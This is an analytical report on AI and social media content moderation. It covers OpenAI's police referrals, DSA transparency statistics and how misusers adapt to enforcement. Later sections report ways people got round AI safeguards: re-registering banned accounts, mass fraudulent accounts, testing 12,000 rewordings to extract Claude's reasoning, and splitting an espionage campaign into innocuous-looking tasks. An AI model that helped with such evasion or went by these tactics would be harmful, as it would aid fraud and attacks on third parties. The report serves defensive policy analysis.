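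Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not publish a figure for any earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, the countries involved or the number of arrests. Without earlier figures, readers can't tell whether referrals rose after the criteria changed. They also can't tell from the total what share of the referrals involved real plots (precision) or what share of real plots OpenAI referred (recall).

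OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

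Going by those dates, the arrest took place around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The case shows that a referral can cross borders and lead to an arrest, but it is not evidence about the 200 referrals OpenAI counted.

It also does not settle whether the referral prevented a murder. If the man meant what he wrote, the referral may have saved a child's life. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A violent sentence could read quite differently if the model's replies had prompted the user for a story or introduced the idea. A company that refers a case should therefore send both sides of the conversation, for the same reason that its own reviewers read flagged messages in context.

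OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to particular figures. The most informative figures would be the number of cases that reached in-depth investigation, the share OpenAI referred to police, and what the police concluded. A count of later attacks by people whose accounts OpenAI had reviewed but not referred would give some idea of what its reviews miss.

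### Missed attacks and wrongful police contact

The cost rule can be adapted to referrals. Let p be the probability that a person will attack, s the chance that the police prevent the attack if they are told, H the harm of an attack and w the harm of wrongful police contact. A referral does more good than harm when:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × w

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful police visit, and the police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about. A referral is then justified when the probability of an attack is above about 0.5%, even though almost everyone near that threshold is harmless. If the police can prevent only one in 50, because reports arrive late or without a name, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. Making reports better therefore justifies more referrals, but sending many vague reports weakens the case for each one.

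People who disagree about referrals often disagree about how much harm a mistaken one does. Police contact may be a polite conversation on the doorstep that does little lasting harm, but it can also mean a search, weeks in custody or an armed response to someone in a mental health crisis. The risks depend on the country. Someone who wrote about violence in a novel or in anger may have to explain private thoughts to an officer who has seen only extracts.

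Referrals also affect people whom companies never report. If users believe that a dark remark may bring the police, some who most need help may stop describing violent thoughts, and a chatbot cannot suggest a crisis line to someone who never mentions the problem. Nobody has published an estimate of this effect for ChatGPT, so it is hard to judge how much it matters, but it would grow with the number of referrals and the publicity they receive.

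Another objection is that private companies can review conversations on their own services and volunteer what they find, while the police ordinarily need legal authority to search someone's private messages. If a law required companies to search for violent intent, US courts might treat the searches as the government's own, a problem that already restricts NCMEC. A duty to report threats that a company has already found would interfere less, but it would recreate the incentive in Takáts's model. A company that faced heavy penalties only for missed attackers would have good reason to refer every angry user.

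Some cases can go to someone other than the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that since July parents with linked accounts receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether a threat is serious and can act without starting a criminal case. Alerting a parent works badly if the parent is the target or the source of the danger. In April OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user might need support. The feature is intended for users in distress and does not replace warning a possible victim.

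Anthropic publishes less than OpenAI about its decisions to report planned violence to the police. Its transparency page gives the number of reports it makes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), including those about imminent risk to a minor, and covers government requests for data, including emergency requests. The page doesn't give the number of planned violence cases that Anthropic itself reported to the police.

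## What Digital Services Act data show about automated and human moderation

AI companies publish little about who or what makes their enforcement decisions. Large social media platforms publish much more because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to record individual moderation decisions and report totals. Most of these decisions concern public posts, advertisements and product listings, but the platforms' pipelines resemble those of AI companies in that software makes most of the decisions and people check a small share.

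### Two public records

When a platform removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its own rules, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons. It also sends a version without personal data to the European Commission's public database. Figures in Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* add up to about 3.7 billion statements for the second half of 2025. Google Shopping alone filed about 59% of them, so readers can learn little about social media from the database total.

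The second record is the transparency report, which gives totals for a whole service. Most services publish one a year, but those the Commission has designated as very large, because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, publish two. Platforms used to choose their own formats and categories, but since early 2026 they have had to fill in common templates. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for Snapchat's report, lists the standard eleven files, including separate files for notices, appeals, automated tools and staff.

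The two records answer partly different questions about a review pipeline.

| Question | Database, for each decision | Report, in totals |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the decision? | A notice of illegal content, another kind of report, or the platform's own initiative | Separate totals for government orders, notices and own initiative |
| Did software find the content? | Yes or no | Number of measures taken by automated means alone |
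| Did software make the decision? | Fully, partly or not at all | Covered by the same number |
| How often is the software right? | Not recorded | Accuracy, precision and recall, by language |
| How fast was the platform? | Dates of the content and the decision | Median time to act |
| Who reviews content? | Not recorded | Number of moderators, by language |
| What happened to complaints? | Not recorded | Complaints, decisions upheld and decisions reversed |

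The DSA lets a platform make its first decision entirely by software. For complaints about those decisions, Article 20 requires supervision by appropriately qualified staff and forbids platforms from relying on automated means alone. These rules also cover complaints from people who reported a post that the platform left up. The law does not set a minimum review time per complaint, however, so a tired reviewer could approve the software's recommendations in seconds.

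### Automation and staffing at four services

The table below covers July to December 2025, the first half-year under the common templates. Maynard compiled the numbers of measures, such as removing, labelling or restricting content and suspending accounts. The platforms reported the precision and recall figures, which Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

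| Service | Measures on own initiative | By automated means alone | Stated precision | Stated recall | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 85.1% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 3,674 |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 86.7% | 96% | 52% | about 7,700, shared with Instagram |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 80.5% | 97% | 73% | shared with Facebook |
| YouTube | 78.2 million | 99.0% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 6,024 |

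YouTube's measures include actions against advertisements, but its precision and recall here cover only users' content. The stated error rate here means the share of automated actions that were wrong, which is 100% minus precision. It ranges from 2.4% at TikTok to about 14% at YouTube.

The templates define "own initiative" broadly, as any measure that did not follow a government order or a formal notice of illegal content. When a moderator removes a post that a user reported for breaking the platform's rules, most platforms count the removal as their own initiative, so these totals include content that the platforms did not find themselves.

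News coverage of TikTok's report gives different numbers from those in the table. Social Media Today reports about 112 million removals in the same half-year, 93.8% of them by software without human review. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives the same two figures. These figures are compatible with the table's 258.7 million measures and 85.1% if the table also counts labels, limits on visibility and other actions short of removal. If so, software alone handled about 78% of those milder actions, and people were more involved in them than in removals.

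The 112 million removals can't be compared directly with earlier totals because, according to Mobile Marketing Reads, they include comments for the first time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, and the addition of comments probably accounts for much of the fourfold rise. TikTok's stated accuracy also fell, from 99.2% to 97.6%. Its software may have made more mistakes, comments may be harder to judge than videos, or TikTok may have changed how it calculates the figure.

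A small error rate still affects many people. TikTok's software removed about 105 million items in six months without human review. If 2.4% of those removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, or nearly 14,000 a day.

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 64 more than in the previous half-year but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Social Media Today also reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two reports of 2026. The reports don't show whether the cuts made decisions worse. Answering that would require the same measure of errors before and after the cuts, and the scope of TikTok's figures changed during this period.

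### Decisions per moderator

The number of measures per moderator roughly indicates how much each platform relies on software. The last column assumes 780 productive hours per moderator in half a year, as in the earlier staffing examples.

| Company | All measures per moderator | Measures not fully automated, per moderator | Time available for each of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 70,400 | 10,500 | 4.5 minutes |
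| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | 29,600 | 4,400 | 11 minutes |
| YouTube | 13,000 | 130 | 6 hours |

YouTube's moderators obviously don't spend six hours on each decision. Moderators also read posts that they leave up, answer complaints, check samples of the software's work and label examples to train it. None of these tasks adds to the number of measures, so a team that spent all its time finding the software's mistakes would look idle by this calculation, although its work could be very useful.

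The choice of unit matters as much. TikTok's moderators have 4.5 minutes for each measure that was not fully automated, but about 25 minutes if only the removals among those measures are counted. Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues note that Meta's count includes moderators for languages such as Spanish and Portuguese who also review content from outside the EU. YouTube describes its 6,024 moderators as language-agnostic without explaining the term. A moderator who speaks three languages may appear three times in the language totals, so adding those totals would overstate the size of a team.

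### Why high accuracy can hide missed violations

When a platform reports that 97% or 99% of its decisions were correct, the figure is usually precision on the content it acted on. The figure may be too high if "correct" only means that no appeal succeeded, because uncontested mistakes then count as correct.

Precision leaves out the violations that the platform never acted on. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules and software removes 100 posts, 98 of them correctly. Its precision is 98%, but its recall is under 10%.

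The common templates list accuracy, precision and recall separately, which should solve this problem. YouTube's figures show why all three are needed. Its stated accuracy for users' content is 98.92%, but its recall is 0.15%, so the software found about one violation in 670. Accuracy can still be high because it counts every post the software correctly left alone. YouTube's three figures imply that about 1.1% of the posts in its test broke the rules, so software that never flagged anything would also have had an accuracy of about 98.9%.

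A recall of 0.15% is so low that YouTube may have measured something other than what the template intended. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube gave ranges instead of averages in this part of its report. YouTube's recall for advertisements is 99.96%.

TikTok's stated recall of 93.8% is identical to the share of removals it made without human review. TikTok may have calculated recall as the share of known violations that software handled rather than people. If so, the figure leaves out violations that neither software nor people found, and it measures how much of the work was automated more than how well violations were detected.

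TikTok reports an accuracy of 91.8%, which is lower than both its precision and its recall. That can happen only if the calculation leaves out most of the posts that TikTok correctly left alone, since including them would push accuracy towards 100%. Facebook seems to have included such posts, because it reports an accuracy that rounds to 100% despite missing 48% of violations. The two companies have probably calculated different things, so Facebook's higher figure does not show that its moderation is better.

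Snapchat reports 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy. These figures can't all describe the same set of cases, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89% or higher. Snapchat may have averaged results from several countries or systems.

Reported precision also varies with its scope. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the precision of its worldwide enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, compared with 96% and 97% in Meta's EU filing for late 2025. The estimated share of mistakes on Facebook is therefore about 9% worldwide, more than double the 4% in the EU filing. The gap does not prove that either set of figures is wrong, because the worldwide figures cover a later period and may include decisions by people as well as software.

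Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that involve a violation. It reports that adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike precision, prevalence includes violations that Meta failed to remove before people saw them. An AI company could make a similar estimate by checking a random sample of conversations, but it would need a huge sample to measure misuse as rare as attack planning.

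### When the two records disagree

The European Commission hoped that the common templates would make platforms easier to compare. As the Commission points out in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the database and the reports now use the same categories, so researchers can check one against the other. Trujillo and colleagues did this in May 2026 for the eight largest social media platforms, comparing 630 million statements of reasons from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' reports for the same period.

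The table shows the number of measures in each record that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules. The two numbers should be roughly equal.

| Service | Database | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
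| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |

Facebook's totals in the database and in its own report differ by about 7%, while YouTube's report contains about 180 times as many measures against users' content as the database. The database has 1.76 million Snapchat actions that followed notices of illegal content, while Snapchat's report has 2,961.

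As Maynard points out, we shouldn't expect an exact match, because one statement of reasons can cover several measures. But that could hardly explain a 180-fold difference, and it can't explain why X filed no statements in this category.

Platforms' reports and their statements in the database also differ on automation. In their reports, Facebook and Instagram attribute over 80% of their measures to automated means alone, but they marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. Pinterest attributes 99.4% of its measures to software alone in its report, but recorded in nearly all of its statements that software did not detect the content and only partly made the decision. X marked almost all its statements as manual while recording that it acted on the same day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

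They suggest two main causes. The first is that platforms seem to produce the two records through partly separate processes, perhaps with different teams. X, for example, received the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its report. The second is that platforms interpret the same terms differently, especially "automated". The templates are ambiguous about this term. Maynard quotes a column heading that refers to detection by solely automated means, but the column's instructions refer to measures taken by solely automated means. If software finds a post and a person decides to remove it, a platform could reasonably count the case as automated or not.

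Amazon's figures for automated moderation differ widely depending on what is counted. In its report, Amazon attributes 15.7% of its measures to automated means alone, while about 88% of its statements in the database record some automated detection. Both figures may be accurate if software finds most of the suspicious listings and people help decide what to do about them. In a layered pipeline, the first figure measures how often software acts alone and the second how often it starts a case.

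Some platforms also file late. X took a median of 30.9 days to send its statements to the database, and TikTok took 17.6 days and sent nothing on 36 days of the half-year. Anyone studying moderation during an election or after an attack would at first see only part of what these platforms had done.

Outside analysts may also disagree. Maynard reports 11.3 million measures for Snapchat, while Trujillo and colleagues report 19.8 million for the same half-year. The quality scores in the study also involve the researchers' judgement, although the differences in counts do not. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an earlier study of 439 million statements, found that the vast majority of moderation decisions were automated. The reports support that general finding, but the database is too inconsistent for ranking platforms by how much they automate.

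Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of full and partial automation, and software that checks each report before publication. The software would catch wrong language codes and missing fields, and could also catch impossible combinations such as Snapchat's. It could not catch figures that are consistent with one another but that a platform calculated using the wrong definition.

### What independent appeals reveal

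The DSA also lets users take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reviews decisions by six social media services, though its rulings don't bind them. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that period it received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of which were eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

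In 72% of its decisions, the centre never saw the content. If a platform fails to send the material within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. These default decisions don't show whether the platform was right, so the table below includes only cases in which the centre reviewed the content.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
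| Removal of content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Leaving reported content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | under 150 | 35% |
| All reviewed cases | about 2,900 | 59% |

The overall figure depends heavily on one type of dispute. About half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those. In all other cases combined, it disagreed 48% of the time.

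People choose which decisions to dispute, so these figures don't measure the platforms' error rates. The centre overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it reviewed, or 49%, while TikTok claims that 97.6% of its automated decisions are correct. Both figures could be accurate if users were about 40 times as likely to bring a dispute that reached review when TikTok had removed their post wrongly as when it had removed it rightly. The centre and TikTok may also interpret the same rule differently.

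The cases about content left up provide evidence of missed violations, which precision does not measure. In each case, someone had reported the post and the platform had still decided to leave it up. The 63% overturn rate therefore suggests that some violations are missed after detection, when a person or a program judges the case. Improving the first automated screen would not correct those mistakes.

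Account suspensions were the hardest decisions to review. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms rarely supplied the content. Some said they could not locate it, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. That may be enough if one post caused the suspension, but would be a poor basis for judging a ban that relied on months of activity. An AI company that bans users for patterns across many conversations would have to keep the relevant parts of that history so that an independent reviewer could check its reasoning.

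### What OpenAI and Anthropic report under the DSA

OpenAI and Anthropic also file reports under the DSA, but the templates fit their products less well. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of 2025 and five services: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots (GPTs), a developer forum, and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI received no orders from EU member states under the relevant part of the law that year.

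The letter explains how to read the accompanying data files, and readers who skip it could misunderstand several of the counts. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension of service, so its suspension total may include people who never lost access. If it hides an item and also closes the user's account, it counts two measures. It sorts notices by the violation alleged, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none.

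OpenAI's median response times also need careful interpretation. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains. If it answered 1,000 notices of one type in a median of one hour and two notices of another type in a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours, even though all but two of the notices were of the type with the one-hour median.

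Anthropic's filing covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, so its figures can't be used to break down the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned worldwide in the second half of 2025. Anthropic notes that the reporting templates are not always suitable for such a service. It reports measures such as instructing its search provider to block web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited content.

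Even complete figures from the two companies would be difficult to compare because they would cover different parts of their products. OpenAI includes the ordinary ChatGPT chat interface, while Anthropic leaves out whatever it considers outside the law's scope. Neither filing's overview gives the share of serious misuse the company detects or the number of conversations a person reads.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, users' wellbeing and public security.

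The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. How far the new duties apply to ordinary chats is less clear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which might suggest a narrow reading. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. If it does, OpenAI would have to assess risks from the conversations in which most misuse takes place.

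Designation also brings independent audits and lets approved researchers request data to study serious risks and test whether OpenAI's countermeasures work. Other researchers have a right only to data that is already public, which would include very little about private conversations.

### What happens to users' reports

User reports are one of the few ways a company can learn about harm that its automated checks missed. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI directs people in the EU to a form for reporting illegal content and promises to review reports under the law and its own policies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting system in September 2025.

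CCDH researchers created an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. They sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful responses one by one. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI sent one reply in the next two weeks. It came after seven days and did not identify which report it was answering.

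The test shows that someone who files a report may never learn what happened to it. It does not show that OpenAI ignored the other 19 reports, since staff could have read them without replying or grouped them together. Because all 20 reports came from one account on one day, they are closer to one or two independent tests than to 20. The DSA requires services to tell people what they decided about a notice of illegal content, but some of the reported answers may have been harmful without being illegal.

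Poor reporting channels also exist outside AI companies. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

When a company doesn't reply to reports, people may also send fewer of them. They have little reason to describe a problem carefully if they think nobody will read their report, and the company then loses evidence about what it missed. Automatic confirmations would take almost no effort and would help, but only if somebody reviews the reports.

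### From public posts to private conversations

The platforms' experience with statistics also applies to AI companies. An AI company that published only the precision of its bans could miss most of the serious misuse and still report a high figure. A total that mixed warnings with bans, or messages with accounts, would be as hard to interpret as TikTok's competing totals. A common reporting template for AI companies would need precise definitions from the start, including what counts as automated, who confirmed that a decision was correct and how the company chose the cases to check.

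The platforms' success with automated removals transfers less well, because many of the violations they remove are common. Suppose 1% of posts on a platform break the rules and its software finds 90% of them with a precision of 97.6%, the figure TikTok reports. The software then wrongly flags about 0.02% of innocent posts. In the invented AI service, where one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 4%. Automatic removal may be reasonable on the platform, but automatic bans on the AI service would punish about 25 innocent users for each real case the classifier catches.

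Thousands of people may see a public post, and any of them can report it, but the only human witness to a private conversation with an AI model is often the person misusing it, who has no reason to report the misuse. Most user reports will therefore concern bad answers from the model, as in CCDH's test, or mistakes in enforcement. A fraud victim might report a message written with an AI model, but would rarely know which company's model the scammer used. So AI companies depend more on their own detection than platforms do, and a low number of user reports is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

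Removing a public post after two days still protects everyone who would have seen it later, while closing an AI user's account after two days prevents only further use.

Outsiders can often judge a disputed post if they can still see it or get a copy. A private conversation may contain medical details, business secrets or thoughts the user has told nobody else, so publishing it to justify a ban would cause a new harm. Independent auditors could instead re-examine a random sample in confidence, but checking for missed misuse would mean reading conversations the company never flagged, which would intrude more on innocent users.

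## How misusers adapt and how a pipeline can respond

When misusers adapt to enforcement, a company's pipeline can lose recall even if nobody changes it. The company may not notice, because fewer flags could also mean that misuse has declined.

### What people do after a refusal or a ban

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus, including how easily it spreads. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude from regions the company doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The operator also used other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

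Larger organisations can prepare replacement accounts in advance. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Another AI developer tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests to find ones that revealed Claude's internal reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

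Misusers can also move to a model with weaker safeguards. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Switching can still reduce harm if the other model is less capable. A researcher who worked on dangerous bird flu viruses used two of Anthropic's less capable models, and Anthropic estimates that the models provided mainly clerical help.

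Publicly exposing an operation can change its methods without stopping it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. When the operators returned, they generated far fewer images with OpenAI's models and used other companies' tools to make videos. A classifier tuned to the images from 2024 would have had much less to flag.

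### When misuse stops paying

A simple model shows what a company can change. Suppose a person gains g from successful misuse and loses L if the company catches them first. If p is the chance of being caught, the expected gain is (1 − p)g − pL. Misuse stops paying when:

p ≥ g / (g + L)

If a misuser gains 100 (g) from an attempt that isn't caught and loses 50 (L) from a ban, the company has to catch at least 67% of attempts to deter them. If L rises to 900, 10% is enough. A company that can't improve its detection may still deter misusers by increasing what they lose from a ban, for example with identity checks that make a lost account hard to replace.

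The formula assumes that detection prevents the gain, g. If the company bans the person only after the model has given a useful answer, the person keeps g and the condition becomes p ≥ g / L.

| Loss from being caught | Detection needed if it prevents the gain | Detection needed if the misuser keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 200 | 33% | 50% |
| 900 | 10% | 11% |

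Blocking answers in real time matters most when misusers can easily replace banned accounts. If losing an account would hurt them badly, a later review deters misuse almost as well.

The model works poorly for people who don't bear the loss themselves. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. A ban would have affected the keys' owners first. A state-backed group may also have little fear of prosecution. Other misusers may act on impulse or misjudge their chance of being caught, so the model fits a planned fraud better than a threat written in anger.

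### Why repeated attempts are not independent

A low detection rate per attempt would catch most persistent misusers if their attempts were independent. With a 5% chance of detection per attempt, about 8% of accounts (0.95^50) would remain undetected after 50 attempts. But attempts by the same person are rarely independent. A classifier that misses one request will probably miss a similar one, and a person who receives a refusal can learn from it.

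| Chance of detection | Accounts undetected after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% every time, independently | 8% |
| 10% for half of misusers, zero for the others | 50% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower after each attempt | 60% |

The first two rows have the same average detection rate at the start, but in the second row the classifier cannot detect half of the misusers, who could continue indefinitely.

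If a misuser makes one attempt from each of 50 accounts and each attempt has a 5% chance of being caught, the company would catch two or three accounts on average and leave the rest open. It would still have a 92% chance of catching at least one, and if it could link that account to the others, it could close most of the network.

### Responses and their costs

Companies can respond to adaptation in several ways, each with a cost to innocent users, staff or the speed of enforcement.

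| Response | Effect on misusers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential thresholds | Gaps in detection take longer to find | Outsiders can't check the rules |
| Random audits | Careful wording doesn't prevent selection | Staff read innocent conversations |
| Delayed or grouped bans | The cause of a ban is harder to identify | Some misuse continues in the meantime |
| Linking accounts | Spreading activity hides less | One mistake can affect many people |
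| Identity verification | Replacement accounts cost more | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
| Trusted access | Sensitive help requires a known identity and purpose | Delays for legitimate newcomers |
| Bug bounties | The company learns of gaps sooner | Payments, and staff time to check reports |
| Sharing signals between companies | Switching provider helps less | One company's mistake can spread |

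Keeping thresholds confidential only slows misusers down, because anyone with enough accounts can test what gets through, as the developer with 12,000 requests did. Confidentiality also makes bans harder to contest, but a company could tell users which policy they broke without revealing the score or signal that led to the ban.

Delaying a ban can reduce total misuse if an early ban would warn the rest of a network. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts and the company has found 20. If it bans those immediately and the other 80 change their habits and escape detection, they produce 2,400 account-days of misuse over the next 30 days. If the company waits five days and then bans 90 accounts together, the total over the same 30 days is 750 account-days. Waiting makes sense for spam, but not for an attack that could hurt someone during those five days. A company can also block dangerous answers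 immediately and delay only the ban.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives an example of grouped enforcement. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to generate promotional social media posts. Investigators followed those posts to the rest of the operation, which included a supposed think tank whose website consisted largely of copied academic work. Of 36 articles they sampled, 34 had appeared elsewhere. OpenAI banned the accounts as a cluster.

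Linking accounts is harder when misusers buy access through resellers. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A reviewer who assumed the account had one user would attribute many people's messages to one person. Anthropic says it tries to trace such networks to the organisation behind them instead of banning accounts one by one. A wrong link can lead to a ban on a whole company, which can cut off dozens of innocent employees.

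### Identity checks and trusted access

Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale of Claude or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, an outside company, Persona, holds each user's ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy or store the images. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users still worried about how the companies would store and use their data.

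An identity check makes a new account harder to get but doesn't guarantee that the account's user is the person on the document. One criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report obtained verified accounts at other online services, partly by taking over sessions after victims had completed real identity checks. Identity checks deter people who would have to risk their own identity more than they deter groups that can steal someone else's.

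Trusted access programmes use identity checks to give vetted professionals help that a company restricts for everyone else. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes such a programme for cybersecurity, which asks applicants for extra identification and information about their professional use. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes an earlier version, states that trusted users must still follow the company's usage policies. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work includes restricted activities, such as finding vulnerabilities.

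These programmes could also reduce reviewers' workload. In the running example, the cascade sends reviewers 855 true flags and about 10,000 false ones a day. If half of the false flags came from professionals who moved to a separate programme, precision in the main queue would rise from 8% to about 15%.

Anthropic argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In two cases it investigated, researchers redesigned toxins for projects that could produce medicines or poisons. Its biological classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify intent in such technical work.

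Vetting has a similar difficulty. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a credentials check alone might not have raised concern. Strict vetting could also exclude independent researchers and small laboratories whose work is harmless. Trusted accounts also attract attackers. Anthropic reports that some groups tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, AI vendors and outside evaluators. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never obtained it.

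Random audits are a much stronger deterrent in a small programme than on a whole service. If the invented service used all of its roughly 11,500 daily reviews on random conversations, a person with ten harmful conversations a day would have only about a 3% chance of being selected in a month. But if a trusted programme had 5,000 accounts and staff audited 100 random ones each week, an account would have an 11% chance of being audited within six weeks and a 65% chance within a year. For someone who would lose 900 if caught and gain 100 from misuse, the threat of audits could be a deterrent within weeks, provided that auditors recognised the misuse.

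Auditing ten conversations from each of the 100 accounts would take about 167 hours a week, or the time of six reviewers. Members could agree to audits when they join, which would be fairer than reading random conversations from people who never expected it.

### Paying for weaknesses and sharing warnings

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic runs such programmes for its classifiers, among other systems. They help most if the company can fix a weakness before many people learn about it. Payments can reach the wrong people. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies whose systems they had broken into.

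Providers can respond to misusers who switch providers or use several at once by sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. In one fraud that Anthropic investigated, a network of more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 fictional people, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Other companies' models produced pictures and suggested replies. The deception was not visible in any single exchange with Claude, and each provider's records covered only part of the operation. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers.

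Anthropic reports that the Frontier Model Forum plans to extend its information sharing beyond its members. The Forum warns that developers have to give enough detail to help defenders without helping attackers. Sharing could also lead several companies to ban an innocent user because one company wrongly flagged them, and a successful appeal at that company might not correct the others' records. Sharing evidence for each company to review would be safer than sharing a list of people to ban.

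### How Anthropic found an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps.

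The attackers hid their purpose and split the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, so the overall pattern revealed more than any single request. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, far more than a person could type.

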